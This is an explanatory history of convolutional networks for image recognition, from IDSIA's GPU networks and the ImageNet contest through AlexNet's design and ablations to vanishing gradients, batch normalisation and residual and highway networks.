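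A year later, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) described averaging the outputs of several networks, many of them trained on differently processed copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, eight networks had an average error of 17.4 per cent individually, and averaging their outputs reduced the error to 11.2 per cent. On a collection of 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters, a single network made 6.5 per cent errors, against 10.0 per cent for the best earlier method. All the earlier methods had started from extracted features, whereas the network started from pixels. It trained in a few days on a GPU and would have needed more than a year without one.

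The group's best-known success came in a traffic sign contest at a 2011 conference in San Jose. A committee of 25 networks misclassified 68 of the 12,569 test images, or 0.54 per cent. The human error rate was 1.19 per cent, according to Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). In 2012 the group also won contests for tracing the outlines of neurons in microscope images and for finding dividing cells in breast cancer tissue.

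### How ImageNet was built and scored

In 2010, the leading contest in object recognition, PASCAL VOC, used about 20,000 images in 20 categories. ImageNet, which a group led by Li Fei-Fei presented in 2009, aimed to cover most English nouns. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms and arranges concepts in a hierarchy, and searched the web for images of each one. To find more images, they added words from the parent category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

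Search results contain many wrong images, so the organisers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. Each worker saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked those that contained the object. Some categories need more votes than others, since more people can recognise a cat than a Burmese cat. So the organisers had at least ten people vote on a sample of images from each category, worked out how much agreement made a label reliable, and collected votes on each remaining image until it reached that level. They later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels. By August 2014, ImageNet held 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories.

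The annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 for validation and at least 100,000 for testing. From 2011 the organisers kept the test labels secret, and entrants sent in their predictions for scoring. Each image had only one label, even if it showed several things. A program that answered "apple" for a picture of a strawberry and an apple might be marked wrong for a correct answer. To avoid this, the organisers allowed five guesses per image and counted an error only if none matched the label. On this measure, called top-5 error, five random guesses would be wrong 99.5 per cent of the time.

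### The contest from 2010 to 2013

| Year | Winner's method | Winner's top-5 error | Runner-up's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | SIFT and similar features, support vector machine | 28.2% | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 25.8% | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Several deep convolutional networks, averaged | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. Their network, now usually called AlexNet, had 60 million weights and took raw colour values as input. The five other teams had error rates between 26.2 and 34.5 per cent. The best of them, from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors and did slightly worse than the 2011 winner, so hand-designed features seemed to have stopped improving. The comparison with 2011 is rough because the organisers had replaced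 90 of the categories with breeds of dog.

The table includes only entries trained on the contest's own images. The Toronto team also entered a version trained on additional ImageNet pictures, which produced the commonly quoted result of 15.3 per cent top-5 error, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. With equal data, the gap was 9.8 points instead of 10.9.

Other entrants adopted deep convolutional networks almost at once. In 2013 the contest drew 24 teams, more than in the previous three years together, and the vast majority used them. By 2014 nearly all of the 36 teams did. Oxford's Visual Geometry Group cut its error from 27.0 per cent in 2012, when it used SIFT features and Fisher vectors, to 7.3 per cent in 2014 with convolutional networks of up to 19 layers. The older methods lasted a little longer in object detection, where a program must find and name every object in a picture.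 The 2013 detection winner still built on hand-designed colour descriptors and used a convolutional network only to rescore the results.

### Who deserves the credit?

Schmidhuber objects to histories that begin with the Toronto network. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), he describes that network as a variant of his group's GPU networks and counts eight international contests his team had won since 2009. He notes that the best method without a neural network made six times as many errors on the traffic signs as his team's committee.

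The dates support much of the case for IDSIA's priority. By February 2012, Cireşan and colleagues at IDSIA had published deep convolutional networks with max-pooling, trained on GPUs by plain backpropagation with shifted and distorted copies of the images. They had also beaten both people and hand-designed features in a public contest. The Toronto team was therefore not the first to do these things. By the same standard, IDSIA's share of the credit is also smaller, because Cireşan and colleagues credit the layered design to Fukushima and LeCun and cite GPU versions of convolutional networks from 2006 and 2009.

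Their images were small, 48 pixels square for the traffic signs and 32 for CIFAR-10, and usually showed a single cropped character or sign. Success on such images did not establish that the method could distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, including 120 breeds of dog, in ordinary photographs with clutter and odd angles. The Toronto team showed that it could, using a much larger network and some new techniques.

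Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet contest and so had an interest in its importance, call 2012 a turning point. Their lists of entrants support this. ImageNet teams still entered Fisher vectors the year after IDSIA won the traffic sign contest, but Toronto's victory changed what most teams entered within twelve months. IDSIA has the better claim to showing first that the approach could win vision contests, but Toronto has the better claim to making the field adopt it.

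### Why the 2012 result persuaded sceptics

Before 2012, computer vision researchers had largely ignored convolutional networks. *A Survey on Deep Learning Methods for Robot Vision* (2018) lists two theoretical reasons: a shallow network can already approximate any function, so depth seemed unnecessary, and deep networks, unlike support vector machines, were not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Results on digits could not show whether convolutional networks were better, because every good method was close to perfect. When Cireşan and colleagues lowered the record error rate on MNIST from 0.27 to 0.23 per cent, they improved on it by four digits out of 10,000. The Toronto team led by almost ten percentage points on ImageNet's 100,000 test images, where chance moves an error rate of 16 per cent by only about a tenth of a point.

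The margin can't be the whole explanation, since the lead on traffic signs was proportionally larger. But a sceptic could attribute that lead to the task, because traffic signs are flat, standardised designs made to be easy to tell apart. ImageNet consisted of the kind of photographs that SIFT and Fisher vectors were meant for, and the losing teams included specialists who had spent years refining those methods. They had the same training images as the Toronto team, and the organisers kept the test labels secret, so nobody could tune a system to them. The Toronto team also won the contest's other main task, which required drawing a box around the object, with an error of 34.2 per cent against 50.0 per cent for the next team.

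The result was also easy to repeat. In 2013, nine teams beat the Toronto team's error rate of 16.4 per cent using only the contest's own training images.

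## Which parts of the 2012 ImageNet network made the difference?

AlexNet, the Toronto team's network, was essentially LeNet 5 with about a thousand times as many weights and several new or unusual features. When the team removed or changed some of its parts one at a time, no single change raised the error rate by more than about two percentage points.

### From a photograph to 1,000 scores

In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe a network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. They first shrink each photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut out the central square and subtract the average training image. The network takes in a 224-pixel-wide patch of this square, with three colour values per pixel.

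The first layer slides 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels over the patch, moving four pixels at a time, and produces one 55 × 55 feature map per filter. (The sizes in the paper fit together only if the patch is 227 pixels wide, since (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55.) Max-pooling then shrinks each map to 27 × 27. After the fifth layer and its pooling, 256 maps of 6 × 6 remain, or 9,216 numbers. The fully connected layers turn these into 1,000 scores, one per category, for the final softmax.

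| Layer | Filters or units | Output | Weights (millions) | Multiplications per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters, 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96, pooled to 27 × 27 | 0.03 | 105 |
| 2 | 256 filters, 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256, pooled to 13 × 13 | 0.31 | 224 |
| 3 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 0.88 | 150 |
| 4 | 384 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 0.66 | 112 |
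| 5 | 256 filters, 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256, pooled to 6 × 6 | 0.44 | 75 |
| 6 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 37.7 | 38 |
| 7 | 4,096 units | 4,096 | 16.8 | 17 |
| 8 | 1,000 units | 1,000 | 4.1 | 4 |

Layer 6 alone has about 38 million weights (6 × 6 × 256 × 4,096) of the network's 61 million, a total the paper rounds to 60 million. The five convolutional layers have 4 per cent of the weights but do 92 per cent of the multiplications, because a filter reuses its weights at every position, whereas a fully connected layer uses each weight once per image.

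The team split the network between two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each, so the filters in layer 2 are 48 maps deep even though layer 1 produces 96. Layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from maps on the same card, while layer 3 and the fully connected layers take input from both cards.

After each of the first two layers, the network also applies local response normalisation. This divides each output a by

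(2 + 0.0001 · Σ a_j²)^0.75,

where the sum covers the outputs of five neighbouring filters at the same position. A strong response from one filter therefore weakens its neighbours' responses.

### Training and overfitting

The team trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 128 images, with two common additions:

change in weight = 0.9 × previous change − learning rate × (gradient + 0.0005 × weight).

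The first term is momentum. If the gradient stays the same, successive changes grow to ten times the size of a single step without momentum, and if it keeps switching sign, they mostly cancel out. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards 0. The learning rate started at 0.01, and the team divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, which happened three times. Training took about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, or about 840,000 updates, and lasted five to six days.

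Overfitting was a serious risk. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so all the labels together supply about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per weight. The team relied mainly on data augmentation and dropout to reduce overfitting.

Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training images and keeps their labels the same. Each time an image came up, the program took a random 224 × 224-pixel patch from the 256 × 256-pixel image and sometimes mirrored it. With 32 × 32 positions and two orientations, each photograph gave 2,048 versions, though they were very similar. The program also shifted the colours at random, along the directions in which colours vary most across ImageNet, to imitate changes in lighting. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that without the patches and mirroring, overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network.

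These tricks would also have helped the older methods. *Return of the Devil in the Details* (Chatfield et al., 2014) tested Fisher vectors with the same kind of cropped and mirrored copies of the PASCAL VOC 2007 images. The Fisher vectors' score rose from 64.4 to 67.2 out of 100, and a convolutional network's rose from 77.0 to 79.9, so augmentation doesn't explain the network's lead. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of learned features, because the network had first trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, whereas the Fisher vectors used only the 5,000 PASCAL training images.

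Dropout was newer, and Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) had introduced it only a few months before the contest, in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*. For every training example, it sets the output of each hidden unit to 0 with probability one half. AlexNet used it in the two layers of 4,096 units. When the trained network classifies a new image, all the units stay on, but the program halves their outputs. Suppose a unit adds up two inputs, 2 and 4. During training, dropout makes the total 0, 2, 4 or 6 with equal probability, which averages 3, the same total that halving both inputs gives.

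Hinton and colleagues give two explanations of why dropout reduces overfitting. A unit can't depend on particular other units to correct its mistakes, so it has to learn a feature that is useful in combination with many different sets of units. Dropout also trains a different random part of the network on each example, so using all the units at test time approximates an average over a huge number of networks that share their weights. On MNIST, dropout in the hidden layers reduced the test errors of an ordinary fully connected network from 160 to about 130 out of 10,000. Dropping a fifth of the input pixels as well reduced them to about 110.

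Hinton and colleagues report that dropout cut the top-1 ImageNet error of an earlier, one-card network from 48.6 to 42.4 per cent. But according to an appendix, the version without dropout lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly without it. The 6.2-point reduction therefore measures the combined effect of dropout and the large layers it made usable, which makes it weaker evidence for dropout than it looks.

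### Removing one part at a time

Krizhevsky and colleagues report the following reductions in error, in percentage points:

| Part | Compared with | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set of convolutional filters, two cards | About half as many, one card | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Local normalisation | None | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Overlapping pooling (3 × 3 windows, two pixels apart) | 2 × 2 windows, no overlap | 0.4 | 0.3 |
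| Random colour shifts | None | over 1 | not given |
| Averaging predictions over ten patches of each test image | No averaging | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| A middle convolutional layer | Layer removed | about 2 | not given |

The first row measures the benefit of a wider network, and the number of cards matters only because it allowed the extra width. The row understates that benefit, as the paper acknowledges, because the one-card network kept its last convolutional layer and fully connected layers at full size. Mishkin, Sergievskiy and Matas (2016), in *Systematic evaluation of CNN advances on the ImageNet*, found a much larger effect in a similar network with smaller images, where halving the width reduced top-1 accuracy from 47.1 to 41.6 per cent.

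Krizhevsky and colleagues considered the ReLU the most important feature of the architecture, but they report only that it made training several times faster, not how it affected the final error. In the network of Mishkin and colleagues, replacing the ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function like the sigmoid, lowered accuracy by 7 points, a larger effect than that of any part in the table.

The first five gains in the table add up to about 6 points of top-1 error. AlexNet's lead over the best Fisher vector system on the 2010 contest images, which the team used for most of its experiments, was 8.2 points (37.5 against 45.7 per cent). It is tempting to conclude that about 2 points remain for everything else, but the effects of separate parts need not add up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, showed this by rebuilding AlexNet, removing whole layers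 and training each version from scratch:

| Version | Top-1 error, training images | Top-1 error, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| All eight layers | 35.1% | 40.5% |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4% | 44.8% |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1% | 71.3% |

Removing one pair of layers reduced accuracy by 4.9 points and removing the other reduced it by 4.3, but removing both reduced it by 30.8. The resulting four-layer network performed poorly even on its training images, so overfitting wasn't the problem. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that a minimum depth matters more than any particular layer. This is plausible, though the four-layer network may also have done badly because its training settings were chosen for eight layers.

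The results also show that a layer's share of the weights is a poor guide to its importance. Layers 3 and 4 have about 1.5 million weights between them. Removing layers 6 and 7 would leave the network with less than a fifth of its weights, yet it did slightly less damage than removing layers 3 and 4. Some of that damage may come from losing dropout, which AlexNet used only in layers 6 and 7. Without those layers, the error fell on the training images but rose on new images, as one would expect from overfitting.

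### Splitting the winning margin

Toronto's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3 per cent, 10.9 points lower than the runner-up's 26.2 per cent. A single AlexNet had an error of 18.2 per cent, which accounts for 8.0 of those points. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the error by a further 1.8 points, to 16.4 per cent. Adding two networks pretrained on all of ImageNet, about 15 million images, lowered it by the remaining 1.1 points.

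Almost three quarters of the lead therefore came from one network. Its advantage was, if anything, larger than this, because the runner-up had also averaged several classifiers. The last 1.1 points are harder to attribute, because the two pretrained networks had seen more images, had a sixth convolutional layer, and increased the number of networks being averaged. One of them alone had an error of 16.6 per cent, 1.6 points lower than a single ordinary AlexNet.

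### What the team did not test

None of the team's ablations changed the number of training images, so they can't show how much AlexNet's accuracy depended on ImageNet's size. Mishkin and colleagues later tested this on a similar network of their own. Its top-1 accuracy was 47.1 per cent with all 1.2 million images, 42.5 per cent with 600,000 and 30.5 per cent with 200,000. Halving the data lowered accuracy more than removing any part did in the team's own table. With very little data, the network did much worse than an older method that used hand-designed features. Zeiler and Fergus trained their version from scratch on Caltech-101, using 30 images from each of about 100 categories, and it reached 46.5 per cent accuracy. The older method had reached 84.3 per cent.

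The team also did not train a comparable network without graphics cards. Such a network would have learned much the same thing, but more slowly. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates the training compute at 6.5 × 10^17 FLOP, which would have taken well over a month on an ordinary processor of the time. That is feasible for one run, but the team had to try many designs and settings. The second card mattered less, since Zeiler and Fergus trained a similar network on a single card of the same model in about 12 days.

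### What later networks kept

Later designers kept most of AlexNet's training methods and changed much of its architecture. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), Simonyan and Zisserman kept the ReLU, momentum, weight decay, random patches, mirroring and colour shifts in their Oxford networks of up to 19 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the much deeper ResNets, kept them too.

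The large filters in the first layer were a weakness. Zeiler and Fergus replaced them with 7 × 7 filters that moved two pixels at a time, and connected the later layers more fully. Top-5 error fell from 18.1 to 16.5 per cent, a bigger gain than local normalisation had given. Simonyan and Zisserman used only 3 × 3 filters. Three such layers in a row cover the same area as one layer of 7 × 7 filters, but need 27C² weights instead of 49C² when each layer has C input maps and C output maps.

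Local normalisation brought no improvement in the Oxford networks and used extra memory and time, so Simonyan and Zisserman dropped it. They also went back to pooling without overlap. Mishkin and colleagues found that either kind of pooling could perform better, depending on how the edges of the maps were padded. The Oxford group gave each of four cards a full copy of the network and a share of every batch, instead of splitting the network between two cards. This produces exactly the same result as training on one card.

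The Oxford networks kept the two layers of 4,096 units, but other designs showed that these layers were unnecessary. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed averaging each final feature map into a single number, a step that has no weights and so can't overfit. In *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues used this averaging in GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry that year, and found that it improved top-1 accuracy by about 0.6 points. GoogLeNet had a twelfth as many weights as AlexNet and was considerably more accurate.

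Dropout had a more mixed history. Szegedy and colleagues removed the large layers that dropout had made usable in AlexNet, but still found dropout essential. ResNets omitted it and used batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch. A few months later, *Wide Residual Networks* (2016) put dropout back, this time between the convolutional layers.

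## Why were deep networks hard to train, and what fixed it?

AlexNet had eight layers in 2012, and the winning entry in the 2015 ImageNet contest included networks with 152. Before then, adding layers beyond the first few had often made a network slower to train or stopped it from learning at all.

### One factor per layer

Take a chain of layers with one sigmoid unit each. Every layer multiplies the previous output by a weight w and passes the total z through the sigmoid, σ. On the way back, backpropagation multiplies the gradient by w·σ′(z) at each layer, where σ′(z) is the slope of the sigmoid at z. Over eight layers, the gradient changes by a factor of

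w1·σ′(z1) × w2·σ′(z2) × … × w8·σ′(z8).

The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)), which peaks at 0.25 when z is 0. With weights near 1, eight layers therefore shrink the gradient to at most 0.25^8, or about 0.000015, of its original size. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, and it gets worse as z moves away from 0. If z is 2 in every layer, the slope is 0.105 and the gradient shrinks to about 0.000000015 of its original size.

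Raising the learning rate doesn't fix vanishing gradients, because a rate high enough for the first layer would make the last one overshoot. Larger weights don't reliably fix them either. A weight of 4 would cancel a slope of 0.25, but large weights also push the weighted sums away from 0, which makes the slope smaller. If the factors exceed 1, the gradient explodes instead. Fifty factors of 1.5 multiply it by more than 600 million. Real layers have many units, so each factor is a matrix and the gradient adds up over many paths, but a long product still tends to vanish or explode unless its factors stay close to 1.

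Hochreiter (1991), in *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen*, a student thesis at the Technical University of Munich, studied this problem in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their outputs back in as inputs. Running one for 100 steps is equivalent to running a network of about 100 layers that share the same weights. Hochreiter observed that in a randomly chosen network, an input from many steps ago has very little influence on the present state, so training fails to detect that the input mattered. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, credits the thesis with the first formal analysis of both vanishing and exploding gradients. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning long-term dependencies with gradient descent is difficult*, showed why the difficulty grows with the interval between an input and the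 output that depends on it. According to *Astronomia ex machina*, many researchers concluded that backpropagation could not train very deep networks from scratch.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) proposed gradient clipping, a simple remedy for exploding gradients, though it can't restore gradients that have vanished. If the gradient is longer than some limit, the program shortens it to that limit and keeps its direction. With a limit of 5, a gradient of (30, 40), which has length 50, becomes (3, 4).

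### What happens inside a sigmoid network

In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) monitored the units of deep feedforward networks during training. The networks' main task was to name the shapes in small artificial images, each with one or two triangles, parallelograms or ellipses. A program could draw unlimited images, so a shortage of data could not explain a failure.

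In a network with four hidden layers of sigmoid units, the outputs of the last hidden layer quickly fell to nearly 0, where the sigmoid is almost flat and passes back almost no gradient. The network recovered slowly, but one with five hidden layers never did. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the early layers, with their random weights, at first supply nothing useful for classifying the inputs, so training lowers the loss by pushing the last hidden layer's outputs towards 0, where they interfere less with the final scores. Tanh, whose outputs run from −1 to 1, is steepest at an output of 0, so the gradient can still get through.

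Zhang and colleagues explain that sigmoids had been popular because they resemble a threshold, and units that either fire or don't seemed natural in networks inspired by the brain.

### ReLU

A ReLU's slope of 1 for positive totals doesn't shrink the gradient. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer convolutional network reached 25 per cent training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster with ReLUs than with tanh units, even with each version's learning rate chosen to make it train as fast as possible. They write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units.

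The test measured speed on the training images, and four layers are too few for a long product of slopes to matter much. It is therefore better evidence that flat regions slow training than that ReLUs make very deep networks possible. Glorot, Bordes and Bengio had reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011) that deep ReLU networks could reach their best performance without unsupervised pretraining when they had large labelled datasets.

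A ReLU has a flat region too, since its slope is 0 for any negative total. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) replaced the zero slope with a small one that training could adjust. This lowered the top-1 ImageNet error of a 14-layer network from 33.8 to 32.6 per cent.

### How large should the starting weights be?

Even with ReLUs, the gradient depends on the weights. A unit's total is a sum of n products, each a weight times an input. If the starting weights are independent, average 0 and have variance v, then

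variance of the total = n · v · (mean square of the inputs).

The inputs are the previous layer's outputs after the ReLU. Totals in that layer are equally likely to be positive or negative, so setting the negative ones to 0 halves their mean square. From one layer to the next, therefore,

variance of new totals = (n·v / 2) · variance of old totals.

The signal keeps its size if n·v/2 is 1, which gives v = 2/n. For a unit with 1,000 inputs, this is a weight variance of 0.002, or a standard deviation of about 0.045. The calculation for the backward gradient is almost the same, because a ReLU's slope is 0 for half of the totals and 1 for the other half, but n counts a unit's outgoing connections instead of its inputs.

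Glorot and Bengio had done a similar calculation for tanh, which is nearly a straight line around 0 and so doesn't halve anything. It gives 1/n for the forward signal and the same formula with outgoing connections for the gradient, and they compromised on 2 divided by the sum of the two counts. The usual practice at the time gave a variance of 1/(3n), which cuts the variance of the signal to a third at every layer. Their test errors with five hidden layers were:

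| Units and starting weights | Artificial shapes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, usual | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% |
| Tanh, usual | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% |
| Tanh, rescaled | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% |

The shapes task has nine possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong 89 per cent of the time. The sigmoid network did hardly better. The differences were much smaller on the other tasks.

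One of their measurements complicates the simple account of vanishing gradients. In a tanh network with the usual starting weights, the gradient shrank as it passed back through the units, but the weight gradients were at first about equally large in every layer. A weight's gradient is the product of the signal coming in and the gradient coming back. Because the signal shrinks towards the output and the gradient shrinks towards the input, their product stays about the same across layers. In this case, a deeper network has smaller weight gradients in every layer, not only the early ones.

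Kaiming He and colleagues tested the ReLU rule, which sets the variance of the initial weights to 2/n, against Glorot and Bengio's. Under the older rule, each ReLU layer halves the signal's variance, so 30 layers shrink its standard deviation by a factor of about 33,000. A 30-layer network learned with the new rule but not with the older one. With 22 layers, both rules worked, but the error started falling sooner with the new one.

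They also examined the common practice of using a standard deviation of 0.01 for the initial weights in every layer. In one of the Oxford networks, with ten convolutional layers, this made the gradient about 17,000 times too small when it reached the second layer. The Oxford group had avoided the problem by training a shallower network first and using its weights to initialize the deeper ones.

The 30-layer network, which He and colleagues made by extending a 14-layer one, had gradients of the right size and trained. But the extra layers did not help, as its top-1 error was 38.6 per cent, compared with 33.8 per cent for the 14-layer network.

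### Batch normalisation

Well-chosen starting weights set the scale of the signals only at the beginning, and training soon changes it. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reset the scale at every step. For each unit, their method takes the totals x across the current batch and computes

x̂ = (x − mean) / √(variance + ε), and then y = γ·x̂ + β.

The tiny constant ε prevents division by 0. If a unit's totals for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean and the variance are both 5, and the normalised values are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by ten would barely change these values, so growing weights no longer make the signal explode. Training sets γ and β along with the weights and can undo the normalisation where that lowers the loss. When the trained network classifies a new image, it uses a fixed mean and variance from the training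 data, so its answer doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

Ioffe and Szegedy, who worked at Google, tested the method on a variant of GoogLeNet:

| Version | Training steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalisation added | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
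| Same, with 30 times the learning rate | 2.7 million | 74.8% |
| Same, with 5 times the learning rate and sigmoid units | never | 69.8% |

Ioffe and Szegedy's paper on batch normalisation reports a 14-fold reduction in training steps, but normalisation alone reduced them by a factor of only 2.3. The rest came with other changes, such as removing dropout and raising the learning rate. Batch normalisation deserves part of the credit for that further reduction, because without it, a fivefold increase in the learning rate made the network's weights grow beyond what the computer could represent. Normalisation also made it possible to train a sigmoid version of the network, which never did better than guessing without it.

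According to Ioffe and Szegedy, deep networks are hard to train because the distribution of each layer's inputs keeps changing as the layers before it change. They called this "internal covariate shift" and argued that normalisation reduces it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018) by adding random noise after the normalisation, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. The layers' inputs became less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet training went almost as well as with ordinary batch normalisation. The same amount of noise stopped the unnormalised network from training at all. Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers are updated. By this measure, normalised networks often had at least as much internal covariate shift as unnormalised ones.

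This is strong evidence against the original explanation. Santurkar and colleagues propose that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient at the current weights remains a good guide over a longer step. They found that the gradient changed far less along a step in normalised networks, nearly 100 times less early in training. That would explain why these networks tolerate high learning rates that make ordinary networks overshoot. The evidence for smoothness is less direct than the evidence against covariate shift, because no experiment changed smoothness alone. But other ways of rescaling the signals also smoothed the loss and sped up training, even though they left the distributions less stable than in an unnormalised network.

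### Deeper networks that fit worse

With batch normalisation and suitable starting weights, networks with dozens of layers could train, but adding layers still made them worse. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, by He and the same Microsoft colleagues, compares two "plain" networks, which simply stack layers, one with 18 layers and the other with 34. The 34-layer network had a higher top-1 error on ImageNet's validation images (28.5 against 27.9 per cent). Its error on the training images was also higher throughout training, so overfitting was not the cause.

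This is puzzling because the deeper network can do everything the shallower one can. If it copied the 18 trained layers and each of its other 16 layers passed its input on unchanged, the two networks would give identical answers. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good, even with three times as many training steps. Vanishing gradients did not seem to be responsible, since the networks used batch normalisation and the team checked that the gradients were healthy. The team guessed that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly, but did not establish why.

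Their remedy was to make "pass the input on unchanged" the easy option. A residual block, usually two or three layers, computes

y = x + F(x),

where x is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute from it. The path that carries x around those layers is called a shortcut or residual connection. To leave the input unchanged, training only has to push the weights in F towards 0. The shortcut has no weights and costs one addition per number, though x and F(x) must have the same size.

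For a single number, the slope of the block is

dy/dx = 1 + F′(x).

If F′ is 0.1 in each of eight blocks, the gradient shrinks to 0.1^8, or a hundred-millionth, of its original size without shortcuts, but grows by a factor of 1.1^8, or about 2.1, with them. If F′ is −0.1, the gradient with shortcuts shrinks to 0.9^8, or about 0.43, of its original size.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote this for any number of blocks. The output of a late block L is the input of an early block l plus everything the blocks in between have added, so

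gradient at l = gradient at L × (1 + derivative of the sum of all the F's in between).

Because of the 1 in the formula, the gradient reaches the early block directly, however small the weights are. The formula is only approximate for the original design, which applied a ReLU after each addition.

An experiment with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 supports leaving the shortcut unchanged. The unmodified network had an error of 6.6 per cent. Halving both x and F(x) in every block raised it to 12.4 per cent, and halving only x raised it above 20 per cent. Halving x in all 54 blocks multiplies the signal carried by the shortcuts by 0.5^54, or about 6 × 10^-17. Replacing each shortcut with a small convolution also raised the error, to 12.2 per cent. Those convolutions could have learned to copy their input, and the training error rose too, so the modified networks were harder to train, not less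 capable.

The formula shows why gradients don't vanish in a residual network, but the team found that they hadn't vanished in the plain networks either, so it doesn't fully explain why residual networks train better. The easier starting point, in which each block only has to learn a small correction, may matter more.

On ImageNet, shortcuts barely changed the accuracy of the 18-layer network but lowered the top-1 error of the 34-layer one from 28.5 to 25.0 per cent. A single 152-layer network had a top-5 error of 4.5 per cent on the validation images. Six residual networks together won the 2015 contest with a top-5 error of 3.57 per cent on the test images. GoogLeNet had won the year before with 6.7 per cent.

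Adding more layers did not always help. On CIFAR-10, a network with 1,202 layers got almost every training image right but had a test error of 7.9 per cent, against 6.4 per cent for one with 110 layers. Its designers attributed the higher error to overfitting. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" (2016) described a design that moved the ReLU off the main path, and a 1,001-layer network of this kind had a test error of 4.6 per cent.

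### Highway networks

Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, had published a similar design from IDSIA seven months before the residual networks. A highway layer computes

y = T(x)·H(x) + (1 − T(x))·x,

where H(x) is the output of an ordinary layer and T(x) is a "gate" between 0 and 1 with weights of its own. When T is near 0 the layer copies its input, and when T is near 1 it behaves like an ordinary layer. The gates start nearly closed, so an untrained network mostly copies. The idea came from the long short-term memory, a recurrent network that uses gates to carry information across many steps.

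In a longer paper two months later, *Training Very Deep Networks* (2015), the same researchers trained both kinds of network on MNIST. Plain networks did well with 10 or 20 layers and much worse with 50 or 100, while highway networks did about equally well at every depth. At 100 layers, the highway network's loss was less than a hundredth of the plain network's.

Srivastava and colleagues were therefore the first to show that shortcuts make 100-layer networks trainable. The Microsoft team simplified the design and showed that the extra depth improved accuracy on a hard task. In their 110-layer network, highway-style gates gave an error of at best 8.7 per cent, against 6.6 per cent for plain addition. This favours the simpler design, though the comparison comes from the team that proposed it.

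### Were these remedies what had been missing?

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes vanishing gradients as one of the problems that held back multilayer networks. The dates of the remedies count against the stronger claim that researchers before 2012 lacked these remedies and not data or hardware. Batch normalisation, the 2/n rule and residual connections all appeared in 2015. AlexNet used none of them, and its initial weights had the fixed standard deviation of 0.01 that He and colleagues later criticised. Cireşan and colleagues had also trained networks with seven hidden layers from random weights by 2011.

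If ReLU's sixfold speed-up over tanh on CIFAR-10 carried over to AlexNet, which took five to six days to train, each run with tanh units would have taken about a month. Training without graphics processors (GPUs) would have added at least as much time. Krizhevsky and colleagues credited GPUs and large labelled datasets with making the network feasible, and expected better results from faster GPUs and bigger datasets alone.

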